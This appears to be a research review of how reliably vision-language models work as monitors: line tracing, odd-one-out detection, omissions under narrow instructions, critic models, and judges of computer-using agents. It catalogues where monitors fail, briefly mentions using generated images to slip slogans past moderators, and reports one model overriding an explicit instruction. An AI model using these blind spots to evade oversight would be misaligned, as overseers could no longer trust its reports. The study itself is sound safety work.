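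Berman and Deng checked which wires caused errors to see whether the models were really tracing them. In the single-colour diagrams, the three strongest models did worse when the wire's ends were farther apart and when it crossed more of the other wires. A model that follows the wire but sometimes loses it would be expected to show both effects, but a model guessing roughly from position could show them too. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

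The human baseline comes from only one evaluator, a member of the research team who was probably familiar with the tasks and took only the main version of each. This evaluator scored 100% on the comparison and jumping tasks and 99.5% on tracing. The main tracing diagrams used five wire colours, so the 99.5% does not apply directly to the single-colour diagrams on which the best model scored 27%.

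These failures are also quite different from gist failure. People cannot tell at a glance where one wire in a tangle leads and have to follow it with their eyes, so a model that loses the wire has failed at careful inspection. In a gist failure, the model misses something a person would see without trying, such as a large failure notice.

### Finding the odd one out

An object that differs from everything around it is a better test of whether models notice what is salient. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) introduced SalBench, a set of 2,514 artificial grids and 2,001 photographs. In each grid, one item differs from the rest in colour, orientation or size. Each photograph shows similar objects with one exception, like a red apple among green ones. The models had to pick from a list all the ways the odd object differed.

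GPT-4o scored 89.2 on the grids but only 47.6 on the photographs. The lower figure is an F1 score, averaged over seven types of feature, and it falls when a model misses a feature or wrongly includes one. A model that correctly answered "colour" but left out "size" would lose marks even though it had noticed the odd object. The abstract calls the figure accuracy, which could wrongly suggest that GPT-4o overlooked the object in about half of the photographs.

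Other results from Dahou and colleagues suggest that noticing the object was not the main difficulty, because showing GPT-4o where it was did not help. When they gave the model the object's coordinates, its score on the photographs was 47.3, almost the same as before. When they drew a red box around the object, the score fell to 42.6.

The scores also varied greatly by feature. GPT-4o scored about 90 for colour, regardless of how many other objects were in the photograph, but only 30 to 36 for size and at most 28 for location. Many of the photographs contain an object that differs from the others in several ways, and it can be a matter of judgement whether a slightly smaller object in a different position counts as different in size, location or both. SalBench is therefore better evidence that models have trouble classifying differences than that they can't see obvious ones.

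The artificial grids avoid that ambiguity because each has only one kind of difference. GPT-4o identified size differences 93% of the time in the easiest grids but 37% in the hardest. The odd item in the hardest grids had between half and one and a half times the area of the others, so some of those differences would not be obvious to a person either.

Older models show a similar pattern on tests from psychology and medicine. In late 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took 51 vision tests, many of which clinicians use to assess patients. All three were good at naming ordinary objects. But on 16 to 18 of the 50 tests with enough human data, each scored more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults, a common threshold for clinical impairment. Overlapping and partly covered shapes were among their main weaknesses. The threshold can exaggerate a gap on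 very easy tests, where nearly all healthy adults get the same high score, so a few errors can put a model below it.

### Where the strongest models stand in late 2026

The models tested so far in this section were all released before 2026, and the newest models are much better at related tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with five other leading models on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. On spatial reasoning about flat images, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0, level with the human score of 95.8, while the other five scored between 79 and 89. On visual logic, it scored 81.1, compared with 87.0 for people and 58 to 68 for the other models.

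These results overlap only indirectly with the older tests. Rasheed and colleagues included BlindTest, a set of simple visual questions whose subway-map task inspired Berman and Deng's wiring diagrams. But they combined their benchmarks into broad capability scores, so the results do not show how well GPT-6 Astra traces a line. The human scores come from the benchmarks' reports, so the people and the models may have worked under different conditions.

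The study also gives some evidence against the idea that reasoning generally harms perception. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on flat spatial tasks when it was set to reason for longer. This result does not rule out harm on pure topology.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) has separate scores for tasks that are closer to global structure. The researchers collected 2,876 questions with short answers. Three people, working independently, had to answer each question correctly within 60 seconds. They could zoom in on the image but not edit it. The researchers also removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the image.

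They gave each model three attempts at every question and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. These are the percentages solved by three of the eight models:

| Type of question | Number of questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen 3.8 Max | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a line | 25 | 28.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Recognising a contour | 61 | 24.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| Recognising a shape | 247 | 61.9 | 84.2 | 89.9 |
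| Counting | 131 | 10.7 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| All questions | 2,876 | 37.2 | 63.9 | 65.6 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, solved 7 of 25 line-tracing questions, and GPT-6 Astra, released that September, solved 21. A failure rate from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how a current model will perform, especially on tasks like line tracing.

However, the sample is small. With 21 correct out of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 94%. The scoring rule is also generous, because one correct answer in three attempts is enough. GPT-6 Astra may have solved those 21 questions on every attempt or only once in three, so its accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 28% to 84%. Single-attempt accuracy is more relevant for a monitor that looks at each image once.

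The benchmark's scores are also lower because Su and colleagues, after checking that people could answer the questions, removed those that models found too easy. Suppose a model correctly answers 9,600 of 10,000 simple questions. If researchers discard 9,000 of the questions it got right, it will score 60% on the remaining 1,000, although its overall error rate is only 4%. Su and colleagues do not report how many questions they removed or which models they used to choose them, so nobody can calculate an everyday error rate from the 65.6% figure. Their results still establish that many questions are easy for people but not for the best models.

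One of Su and colleagues' examples, a picture of zigzag stripes that form a panda, closely resembles HC-Bench. In three attempts, GPT-6 Astra answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once, and three other models also failed every time. The researchers say the models relied on local features, such as the shape of the ears and the colour of the stripes, without combining them into the overall outline. This comes close to a gist failure, since the question was only what animal was in the image, and three people had recognised it. But it is a single example, and the researchers warn that their examples do not show how common such errors are.

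Different models can also fail on the same images. In an earlier round of tests, all eight models failed the same 15 of the 61 contour questions in each of three attempts. Adding a second model to check the first would not have helped with those questions.

PerceptionBench, another benchmark from 2026, has questions in ten categories of visual skill, based on known model failures. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the benchmark's public leaderboard as of 21 September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol led with 59.7%, and GPT-6 Astra was not listed. The category that sounds closest to global structure is "contextual integration", in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 61.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.0%.

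Models may score low on PerceptionBench because they miss fine detail rather than the structure of the whole image. Yao and colleagues trained a Qwen model to crop parts of an image and look at them again. It scored about 60% with enlarged crops and 52% with the same crops not enlarged. Enlarging a small region makes detail clearer but adds nothing about the rest of the image. At least some of the questions must therefore depend on fine detail, which is the opposite of what HC-Bench measures.

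GPT-6 Astra scores at human level on flat spatial reasoning and 65.6% on HumanSightBench. These results are compatible given how the researchers chose the questions. The best current models solve most standard puzzles about layout and shape, but researchers who search for easy images that the models get wrong can still find plenty. It is still unclear how often such images appear in the material a monitor has to check.

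### How far artificial images predict real failures

Zhou and colleagues use artificial images, such as randomly generated trees and mazes of identical wires, that few monitors will ever see. They defend this choice on two grounds. Real photographs mix many properties together, which makes it hard to test one alone. Artificial images also limit how much a model can rely on things it has seen before. Zhou and colleagues compare them to Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that uses abstract patterns so that people's scores depend less on what they already know.

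This is a good defence of using artificial images to isolate an ability, but it does not show that the ability matters for real evidence. Psychologists can relate people's scores on Raven's test to their performance on other tasks, but *TopoPerception* offers no such comparison for models. Its scores also could not be used to predict which of the seven models would be more reliable on real images, because all seven were effectively guessing.

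Results on artificial images can overstate or understate how well models handle real ones. On SalBench, GPT-4o did much better on artificial grids than on photographs, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared artificial anomalies with real ones. But models failed almost completely on hidden words and random trees, while in Murlidaran and Eckstein's study, models from about the same period described scenes nearly as well as the best human describers.

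Local clues probably explain much of that contrast, because they let a model describe a scene correctly even if it has a poor grasp of how the parts fit together. Failures on purely global images should therefore predict few errors on ordinary photographs. These failures are more relevant to evidence in which the parts stay the same but the relation between them changes.

Diagrams are the clearest case of structure that only the whole image shows. Suppose an agent has to connect a database to a backup server in a network diagram, but attaches the line to the printer beside it. The icons and labels are the same as if the agent had succeeded, so a monitor has to follow the line to discover the mistake. Checking whether a safety fence in a photograph goes all the way round a hole can pose a similar problem. Each panel may look sound on its own, and a gap may be hard to recognise without following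 the whole fence.

Someone may also create a difficult image deliberately. Li and colleagues made their pictures with Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, and a person could use the same method to get a banned slogan past an automated moderator. The artificial picture would then be the evidence the moderator had to judge. The eleven models that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 would have missed nearly all such slogans at full size, even when asked whether the picture contained anything hidden.

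## Do models leave out obvious things they were not asked about?

Models asked about one thing often leave out other obvious things, including some they would report if asked for everything notable. For example, a monitor that only has to check the delivery address on an order form may not mention that the payment failed. Most tests of global structure, including SalBench by Dahou and colleagues, could not reveal such omissions because their questions were directly about the target.

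### People who missed the gorilla

The research on models copies a line of experiments on people. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black, and asked them to count one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman wearing a gorilla suit or carrying an open umbrella walked through the game, staying on screen for five seconds. Of the 192 people in the final results, 46% did not notice her. In an earlier study that Simons and Chabris describe, people who watched a similar video without counting anything always noticed the woman.

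People missed her more often when they had to count bounce passes and aerial passes separately (55%) than when they kept a single count (36%). They also noticed the black gorilla more often when they were following the team in black (58%) than when they were following the team in white (27%).

Expertise does not prevent these misses. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites a 2013 experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe in which radiologists searched chest scans for small growths called lung nodules. The researchers had added a matchbook-sized gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it, although many had looked straight at it. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They interpret this as a sign of skill, since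 experts are good at ignoring what they don't need and the gorilla was largely irrelevant to matching the prints.

The same filtering can also hide things that matter. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers five radiology studies, some of which used unexpected findings that were medically important, such as a large breast mass. Shin also cites a case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity after being asked to rule out melanoma.

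### Counting ribs

Shin tested models for a similar effect in June 2026, with one experiment on images and another on text. For the image experiment, Shin took 12 chest images from public sources and added a yellow star or a faint, see-through disc to the left or right lung, which made 48 test images. Four models received each image with a narrow instruction to count the pairs of ribs carefully, and also with an open instruction to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial". Two language models then judged whether each answer mentioned the added object.

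Shin's measure, the Inattentional Gap, compares a model's two answers about the same item:

$$\text{gap} = R_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{narrow}}$$

Each *R* is 1 if the answer reports the unrequested content and 0 otherwise. Shin counts only items for which *R*<sub>open</sub> is 1, so an object that the model cannot identify under the open instruction does not count as an omission. The average gap over the remaining items is the share of reportable objects that the model left out when it had a narrower task.

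These are the results for the star. The last column follows from Shin's reporting rates and significance tests, and includes only images for which the model gave a valid answer to both instructions.

| Model | Reported while counting ribs | Reported under the open instruction | Left out while counting, among stars reported under the open instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 96% | 21 of 21 |
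| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 79% | 17 of 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 79% | 7 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 88% | 8 of 21 |

No model did the reverse, reporting a star while counting ribs but leaving it out under the open instruction, so random variation between answers is an unlikely explanation. Results for the disc were similar, with both GPT models at 0% while counting and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70%.

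A model that claims to see artificial objects in every image would do well under the open instruction without recognising anything. To check for this, Shin also gave the models 11 of the images with nothing added. No model reported an artificial object while counting ribs. Under the open instruction, GPT-4o reported one in 36% of the images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 18%, GPT-4o mini in 9% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. GPT-4o's score for the star may therefore be partly due to a tendency to report artificial objects, which the wording of the instruction probably encouraged. But GPT-4o reported an object in 86% of the matching images that contained one, so it could to some extent tell images with an added object from those without.

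Shin later discovered that two of the 12 source images were duplicates and that two others were an anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment rather than X-rays. With all four removed, GPT-4o still reported the star in none of the images while counting and in 94% under the open instruction.

The models left out conspicuous content that they could otherwise report, but the experiment does not measure gist failure. Each added object was 4% as wide as the image and had no bearing on what the rest of the image meant. Someone who called the picture a chest X-ray would have given its gist with or without the star. Shin also ran a pilot with real medical findings, in which a model reported an enlarged heart under the open instruction but omitted it when counting ribs. The judges disagreed too often about such findings for Shin to calculate a reliable rate.

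### Leaving out a collapsed lung

The text experiment used 64 written descriptions of scans, each combining a lung nodule with a second, life-threatening finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with trapped air that can press on the heart). When Shin asked for all significant findings, the same four models reported the second finding almost every time. But when Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second finding for 8% of the descriptions, GPT-4o mini for 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 53%.

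The lowest rates may be slightly too low, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin repeated the test three weeks later and had the judges read whole answers, the two GPT models reported the second, life-threatening finding in about 20% of scenarios and completed the nodule work-up in about 90%. In 69% to 75% of scenarios, they completed the work-up but left out the life-threatening finding, so a reviewer who checked only the work-up would have found nothing wrong.

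A stricter instruction, to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, reduced reporting to zero in all four models, but this result is less informative because the instruction forbade the report. Shin also wrote 36 driving scenarios with hazards such as a child entering the road. When asked only for the status of the vehicle in front, the models still mentioned the hazard 58% to 97% of the time. Shin attributes the difference to how striking the hazards were, although the driving scenarios differed from the medical ones in other ways.

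A collapsed lung is closer to gist than a star is, because it changes what the whole scan means for the patient, much as the failed payment changes what the order form means. But the models read descriptions that named every finding, so they did not have to recognise anything in an image. Shin's image experiment did not test gist, so neither experiment shows whether models leave out the gist of an image.

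### Longer answers and different models

In the gorilla experiment, a harder counting task made people more likely to miss the gorilla. Shin looked for the same effect in 24 of the medical text scenarios by asking between zero and three questions about the nodule. With no questions, the models always reported the second finding. A single question reduced the reporting rate almost to zero, but further questions did not consistently lower it. With three questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the finding 88% of the time, while the GPT models stayed at zero.

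Shin attributes the omissions to "output scope", meaning how much the model tries to cover. Answers averaged 1,770 characters with no question about the nodule, 189 with one, 435 with two and 1,046 with three. A short answer leaves little room for anything beyond the question. If this explanation is right, a monitor that returns only a verdict such as "task complete" is especially likely to leave things out. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the GPT models kept omitting the finding as the number of questions grew. Shin also did not vary length separately from the number of questions.

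More capable models did not reliably do better. Shin gave the 24 text scenarios to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, never reported the second finding in a valid answer to either narrow instruction. Many of its answers were empty because its reasoning used up the length limit. This left only 9 scenarios for comparison under the work-up instruction and 21 under the stricter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding at most 9% of the time.

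Claude Opus 4.8 reported the second finding in 83% to 96% of scenarios. One of its answers described the finding as something "I can't ethically ignore", despite the request to cover only the nodule. In a further test, Shin forbade any mention of other findings and told the model that mentioning one would count as a failure. Opus still reported the second finding 96% of the time. Shin suggests that companies differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers in training, but could not check this without access to the training. The result shows that a narrow instruction need not lead to omissions, at least in text. Shin did not give Opus the rib-counting task.

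### Is the model only following instructions?

One could object that the models did what Shin asked, because the request was for a rib count and did not mention stars.

Shin replies that instructions also cause this omission in people. Simons and Chabris's viewers missed the gorilla because they were counting passes. On this view, following the instruction is how the omission happens, so it is not a rival explanation. Shin adds that obedience makes the problem more dangerous, because a model that follows a badly chosen question more closely will leave out more of what the question failed to anticipate.

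This is a good argument that the omissions can do harm, but it leaves out a difference between the experiments. Simons and Chabris asked their viewers about the unexpected event as soon as the counting was over, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla, or a woman with an umbrella, walk across the screen. Only one person who had not mentioned the event in reply to the first question mentioned it in reply to a later one, so most of the others had evidently not noticed it. Shin asked the models no follow-up question after the rib count. A person who saw the gorilla but reported only the number of passes would have produced the same result as GPT-4o. Shin accepts that the experiments measure what models report, and that the cause is probably different from the limited attention that explains the human result.

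The human result may also be less clear-cut than it seemed. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) describes newer research that found signs of awareness in people who had not knowingly seen an object.

There is some evidence that an instruction changes how a model processes an image, as well as what it writes. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared people's eye movements with maps of the areas a Qwen model prioritised in 2,413 scenes. When the model's task was to search for an object that wasn't there, its maps matched the eye movements of people doing the same search (average correlation 0.45) better than those of people looking freely (0.19). When the model had no search target, its maps matched free viewing better (0.48, versus 0.35 for search). This does not show that the model lost the information in the areas it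 gave less priority.

An omission has the same effect on someone relying on a monitor's answer, whatever its cause. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If the model can recognise the content but leaves it out, asking a different question should be enough.

### The same image with a different question

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a direct question helps, using 654 images paired with requests that had a hidden problem, such as a missing object or a product page that named one brand of lipstick in its title and another in its specifications. Given only the request, o3 pointed out the problem 31% of the time and GPT-4o 35%. When the researchers asked directly about that type of problem, the rates rose to 83% and 65%.

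Part of the rise comes from the format. The direct questions were yes-or-no, and every question of the same type had the same correct answer, so a model that habitually said "no" could get full marks on some types. That habit cannot explain o3's result, because o3 scored at least 75% on all four types. GPT-4o scored 90% or more on three types but only 29% on contradictory pages, slightly worse than when it had to raise the problem unprompted.

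Yan and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. GPT-4o identified the problem in its reasoning 41% of the time but in its final answer only 18% of the time. This is more direct evidence than Shin's that a model can recognise something and still not report it.

Models sometimes leave out the gist of a scene. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired everyday photographs with ordinary questions that do not mention a danger in the picture. In one example, the user asks which direction to take to reach a certain street, and the photograph shows that the road is badly flooded. An answer that gave the right direction without mentioning the flood would miss the most important thing about the scene. On average, the 18 models tested warned of the danger in 31% of unsafe cases. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 57%.

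Those figures include failures other than overlooked scenes. Recognising some of the dangers takes specialist knowledge, such as whether ibuprofen is a suitable treatment for insomnia, and the researchers counted a refusal to answer as a failure. They did not report how the models described the same photographs when given an open instruction, so a model that failed to warn about the flood might not have recognised it, or might have recognised it and answered only the question. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

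Even the format of a question can affect the answer. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took questions that three small, openly available models had answered correctly in their own words and rephrased them as yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The models then got more than 15% of them wrong. In one model, the share of attention on the relevant part of the image fell from 19% to about 12% or 13%. The test left out questions the models had first answered wrongly, some of which they might have got right in the new format, so overall accuracy may have fallen by less. The questions were all narrow in content, but the result is still a reason for caution when asking a monitor for a bare yes or no.

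### Open instructions also have a cost

Models can still miss things when given an open instruction. In *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) told models to alert the user to any danger, without naming one. The test had 128 sets of one to four AI-generated pictures, each showing an everyday risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, identifying the risk in 71% of its answers, but it found the risk in all 16 attempts for only 55% of the sets.

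Yuan and colleagues then retested Gemini 2.5 Pro and a weaker model, GPT-4.1 nano, on the risks they had missed, both in the pictures and in a parallel test with written logs. This time they gave the models the relevant safety rule and asked whether anything broke it. The models identified 68% to 93% of these risks. A model can therefore omit a danger it can recognise, even when its only task is to report dangers. Shin's measure would not count this, because it excludes anything the model leaves out under the open instruction. Because every case contained a real risk, the follow-up does not show how often the models would report a broken rule when none had been broken.

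Open instructions can also lead to more false reports. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, gave six models 856 chest X-rays and compared a request for all visible findings with a question about one finding. GPT-5.1 invented or missed at least one finding in 87% of its answers to the open request, compared with 30% for the single question. Across all its answers, it invented about three findings for every one it missed.

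This comparison makes the open instruction look worse than it is, because a full description can go wrong on any of 12 types of finding, while the answer to a single question can go wrong on only one. Scores on the single questions can also be misleadingly high. Gemini 3 Flash made errors on 21% of these questions, but it tended to answer "yes", and "yes" was correct 79% of the time. When Wang and Li gave equal weight to findings that were present and absent, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. Even so, a monitor that has to list everything notable has more opportunities to raise a false alarm.

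### A second model as critic

Shin also tested a way to recover omitted findings without broadening the task. In 24 text scenarios, GPT-4o mini wrote a work-up of the nodule and omitted the life-threatening finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each work-up with the original description and had to flag any critical finding the work-up had left out. It flagged all 24.

A critic that raised an alarm about every report would have achieved the same score, so Shin also ran the pair of models on 24 scenarios with no second critical finding. The critic raised a false alert in three of them, or 12%. In one, it disputed the classification of the nodule and the recommended follow-up. In the other two, it objected that the work-up had omitted a statement that something was normal or stable. It did not invent an acute illness in any of the three. With so few scenarios, the actual false-alert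 rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%, which would make a large difference when a monitor checks thousands of items.

The critic read text descriptions instead of images, and each description already stated the missing finding, so the critic only had to compare two pieces of writing. A critic for screenshots or photographs would first have to recognise what the other model had left out. In the rib-counting experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the star in only 88% of images under the open instruction, even though it mentioned artificial objects. As a critic of images, the model would probably have missed some of the stars.

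## How reliably do models judge screenshots from computer-using agents?

Models that judge computer-using agents still make many mistakes on difficult runs. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues), a benchmark published in October 2026, the most accurate judge passed 10% of the failed runs in the hard set and rejected 28% of the successful ones. These figures do not show how many of the errors were gist failures, because a judge can also overlook a small detail, reason badly about a screen it has read correctly, or need evidence that no screenshot shows.

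### What a judge receives and how researchers check it

A judge receives the user's instruction and some or all of the trajectory, such as the list of actions, every screenshot, a selection of screenshots, or only the last one. It returns a verdict of success or failure, often with a short reason. Here, a miss is a failed run that the judge passes, and a false alarm is a successful run that it rejects.

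A long run can produce hundreds of screenshots, so designers have to decide how the judge will get through them. A direct judge receives the whole trajectory in one request, usually with the screenshots shrunk to fit. An agentic judge receives a folder of files and uses tools to open the screenshots it selects. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, describe a third method, BJudge, which turns the screenshots into text first:

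1. For each action, a model receives the screenshot from before it, with a marker where the pointer will act, and a screenshot taken three seconds after it, with an enlarged crop around the pointer.
2. The model writes down what changed.
3. The software joins these statements into a narrative of the run and adds the first and last screenshots.
4. A second model compares the narratives of several attempts at the same task and picks the best attempt.

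GPT-5 Mini made ten attempts at each task, and the attempts that BJudge picked succeeded 60.2% of the time. The success rate was 56.0% when the second model worked from screenshots alone, although it then saw only five screenshots per attempt.

Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels or with a script that inspects the final state of the computer, such as the contents of a saved spreadsheet. Scripts make mistakes too. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested BJudge on 159 tasks for which GPT-5 had produced at least one success and one failure. According to the scripts, BJudge picked a successful attempt 78.4% of the time. The researchers then examined the 35 tasks on which BJudge and the scripts disagreed and found BJudge wrong on only 12, which raised its accuracy to 92.8%. Many of the scripts accepted only one way of completing the task. The true figure may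 be somewhat lower, because the researchers checked only the disagreements.

### Long runs that fit a different instruction

To create failed runs without relying on agents' mistakes, Lù and colleagues had professional annotators write pairs of closely related instructions, carry out both on a real computer, and record every action and screenshot. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other one. In one failed pairing, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the annotator draws a pentagon. The annotator then does the recolouring and export exactly as requested, so most of the 115 steps look right.

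The benchmark has 1,373 of these pairings, 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median of 121 steps. To find the hard ones, the researchers had three openly available models judge each run eight times. A run went into the hard set if no more than 18 of the 24 verdicts were correct. These are the results on the 528 hard runs for five of the eleven judge models, in per cent:

| Judge | Type | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
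|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Agentic | 10.0 | 28.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct | 19.3 | 43.6 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agentic | 10.3 | 34.4 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 15.3 | 30.0 | 77.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agentic | 24.6 | 23.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Agentic | 34.6 | 24.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Direct | 38.5 | 6.2 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Agentic | 28.9 | 32.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Direct | 52.8 | 14.1 | 66.5 |

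Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on failed runs and on successful runs, so guessing scores 50%. The errors include some missing or unreadable answers as well as wrong verdicts.

Judges differ in which error they make more often. Of the 19 combinations of model and method in the main results, 12 passed failed runs at a higher rate than they rejected good ones. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of the agentic judges, rejected good runs about three times as often as they passed failed ones.

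Letting a judge choose its own screenshots helped GPT-5.5 but made Qwen 3.6 27B less accurate. Such a judge may also never open the screenshot that matters. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per run on average and Claude Opus 4.7 about 8. Two Gemma models opened about one, the minimum the prompt specified, and did no better than guessing.

These error rates are higher than one would expect on ordinary runs because the researchers chose the hard set for its difficulty. On the 683 easier runs, balanced accuracy was 92.6% for GPT-5.5 and 94.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both models date from April 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The human labels are also open to doubt. The researchers dropped 327 of the 850 recordings that were supposed to be successes because reviewers could not resolve their concerns about them.

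The benchmark also provides little evidence about gist failure, because in every failed run the agent competently performs a slightly different task. When the researchers withheld the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9% of the runs successful, whether or not they matched it. To catch these failures, a judge has to compare the run with each requirement in the instruction. Lù and colleagues note that their design leaves out crashes, stalls and endless loops, the failures most likely to be visible in the overall state of the screen.

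Some failed runs did what the user asked but also did something harmful or risky that the user had not requested. GPT-5.5 identified only 24.1% of these side effects across the whole benchmark. This figure understates how often it rejected such runs, because a run counts only if the judge also named the right type of mistake. GPT-5.5 missed about 30 failed runs in the hard set, so it must have rejected at least 77 of the 107 that had side effects, often while naming the wrong type of mistake.

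### Shorter runs by real agents

The failed runs in *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) contain mistakes the agents made themselves. The benchmark has 272 runs by seven agents on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. People labeled 139 of the runs as successes and 133 as failures. Each run had fewer than 25 steps. The judges were seven openly available models, which are now well behind the best.

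The researchers compared two prompts. The lenient one told the judge to describe each screenshot and then decide whether the agent had completed the task. The strict one also asked for unnecessary steps, the first mistake and a better action. The results for the two strongest judges, in per cent, were:

| Judge | Prompt | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | Lenient | 29.3 | 7.2 | 82.0 |
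| GLM-4.5V | Strict | 16.5 | 23.0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Lenient | 34.8 | 19.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Strict | 18.0 | 30.9 | 75.4 |

Changing the prompt hardly affected accuracy, but it reversed whether judges more often passed failed runs or rejected successful ones. Even a single model therefore has no general tendency toward one error or the other. According to *CUARewardBench*, the strict prompt led judges to reject successful runs over minor imperfections, while the lenient one led them to pass failed runs that looked reasonable. Someone who mainly wants to catch failures would do better with GLM-4.5V on the strict prompt, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

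The researchers reduced both errors by accepting a verdict only when three judges agreed: GLM-4.5V with each prompt and Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the strict one. The published rates imply that 178 runs received a verdict and that 15 of those verdicts were wrong. The other 94 runs, about a third, received no verdict, so a person would have to review them.

### Judging from the last screenshot

The simplest approach is to judge only the agent's end state. In *Are We Done Yet?*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2025) tested this on 1,260 tasks, such as switching the computer to dark mode, in 42 built-in macOS applications. Three agents attempted the tasks, and five models then used the instruction and the final screenshot to judge each attempt "done" or "not done". Their accuracy against human labels ranged from 52% to 73%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

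Accuracy alone is hard to interpret because a judge that always answers "not done" will score 70% if the agent fails 70% of its tasks. The study does not give miss or false-alarm rates, so readers cannot tell which error was more common.

The verdicts were still useful to the agents. When a judge answered "not done", the agent received the judge's explanation and tried again from where it had stopped. Success rates rose by an average of 27% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40% to about 51%. Part of that gain may have come from the second try itself, because the comparison was with a single attempt.

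A final screenshot can be enough to check a dark mode setting, which changes the whole screen. But on the long runs that Lù and colleagues recorded, a judge given only the instruction and the last screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing. With the list of actions and no screenshots, the judge reached 57.7%. Most of these tasks used two applications, and the last screenshot may show only one of them.

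Mistakes can also happen long before anyone could notice them. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 619 failed runs back to the step that caused the failure. The mistake became evident a median of 17 steps later. In one run, an agent failed to open a user's order history at step 3 but carried on, and the problem became evident only at step 43, when the agent reported that it had placed the user's usual order. A judge that sees only the end of such a run may find a plausible order on the screen and no sign that it is the wrong one.

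### Three causes of wrong verdicts

When a screenshot judge gets a run wrong because of what it saw, it may have missed the overall state of the screen or a small detail, or the evidence may never have been on screen. Only the first is a gist failure, and only if the judge also got the details right.

The most detailed published analysis covers 53 wrong verdicts by GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt, nearly all the errors it made. *CUARewardBench* sorts them into five categories, which only partly match these three causes:

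| Published category | Errors | Share | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | 35.8% | None of the three: the judge had read the screen correctly |
| Visual understanding | 16 | 30.2% | Overall state or small detail |
| Action understanding | 9 | 17.0% | Unclear: the judge misread what happened between two screenshots |
| Missing knowledge | 8 | 15.1% | None of the three: the judge did not know what success required |
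| Limits of screenshots | 1 | 1.9% | Never on screen |

The 30.2% is not a gist-failure rate. The only visual error the researchers describe involved a small detail. An agent had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge passed the run. If all the other visual errors and all the action errors came from missing the overall state, gist failures would account for 24 of the 53 wrong verdicts, but the true number could be much lower. These counts also leave out runs in which the judge misread the state of the screen but happened to reach the right verdict.

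More than half of the errors would have remained even if the judge had perceived everything on screen. In one reasoning error, GLM-4.5V stated that the agent had correctly set the decimal separator to a comma, then reversed that conclusion. In a knowledge error, the user had asked for larger text, but the agent magnified the entire screen. The judge passed the run because it lacked the knowledge that the Ubuntu operating system has separate settings for text size and screen magnification. A magnified screen is hard to overlook, so the judge probably saw the main change.

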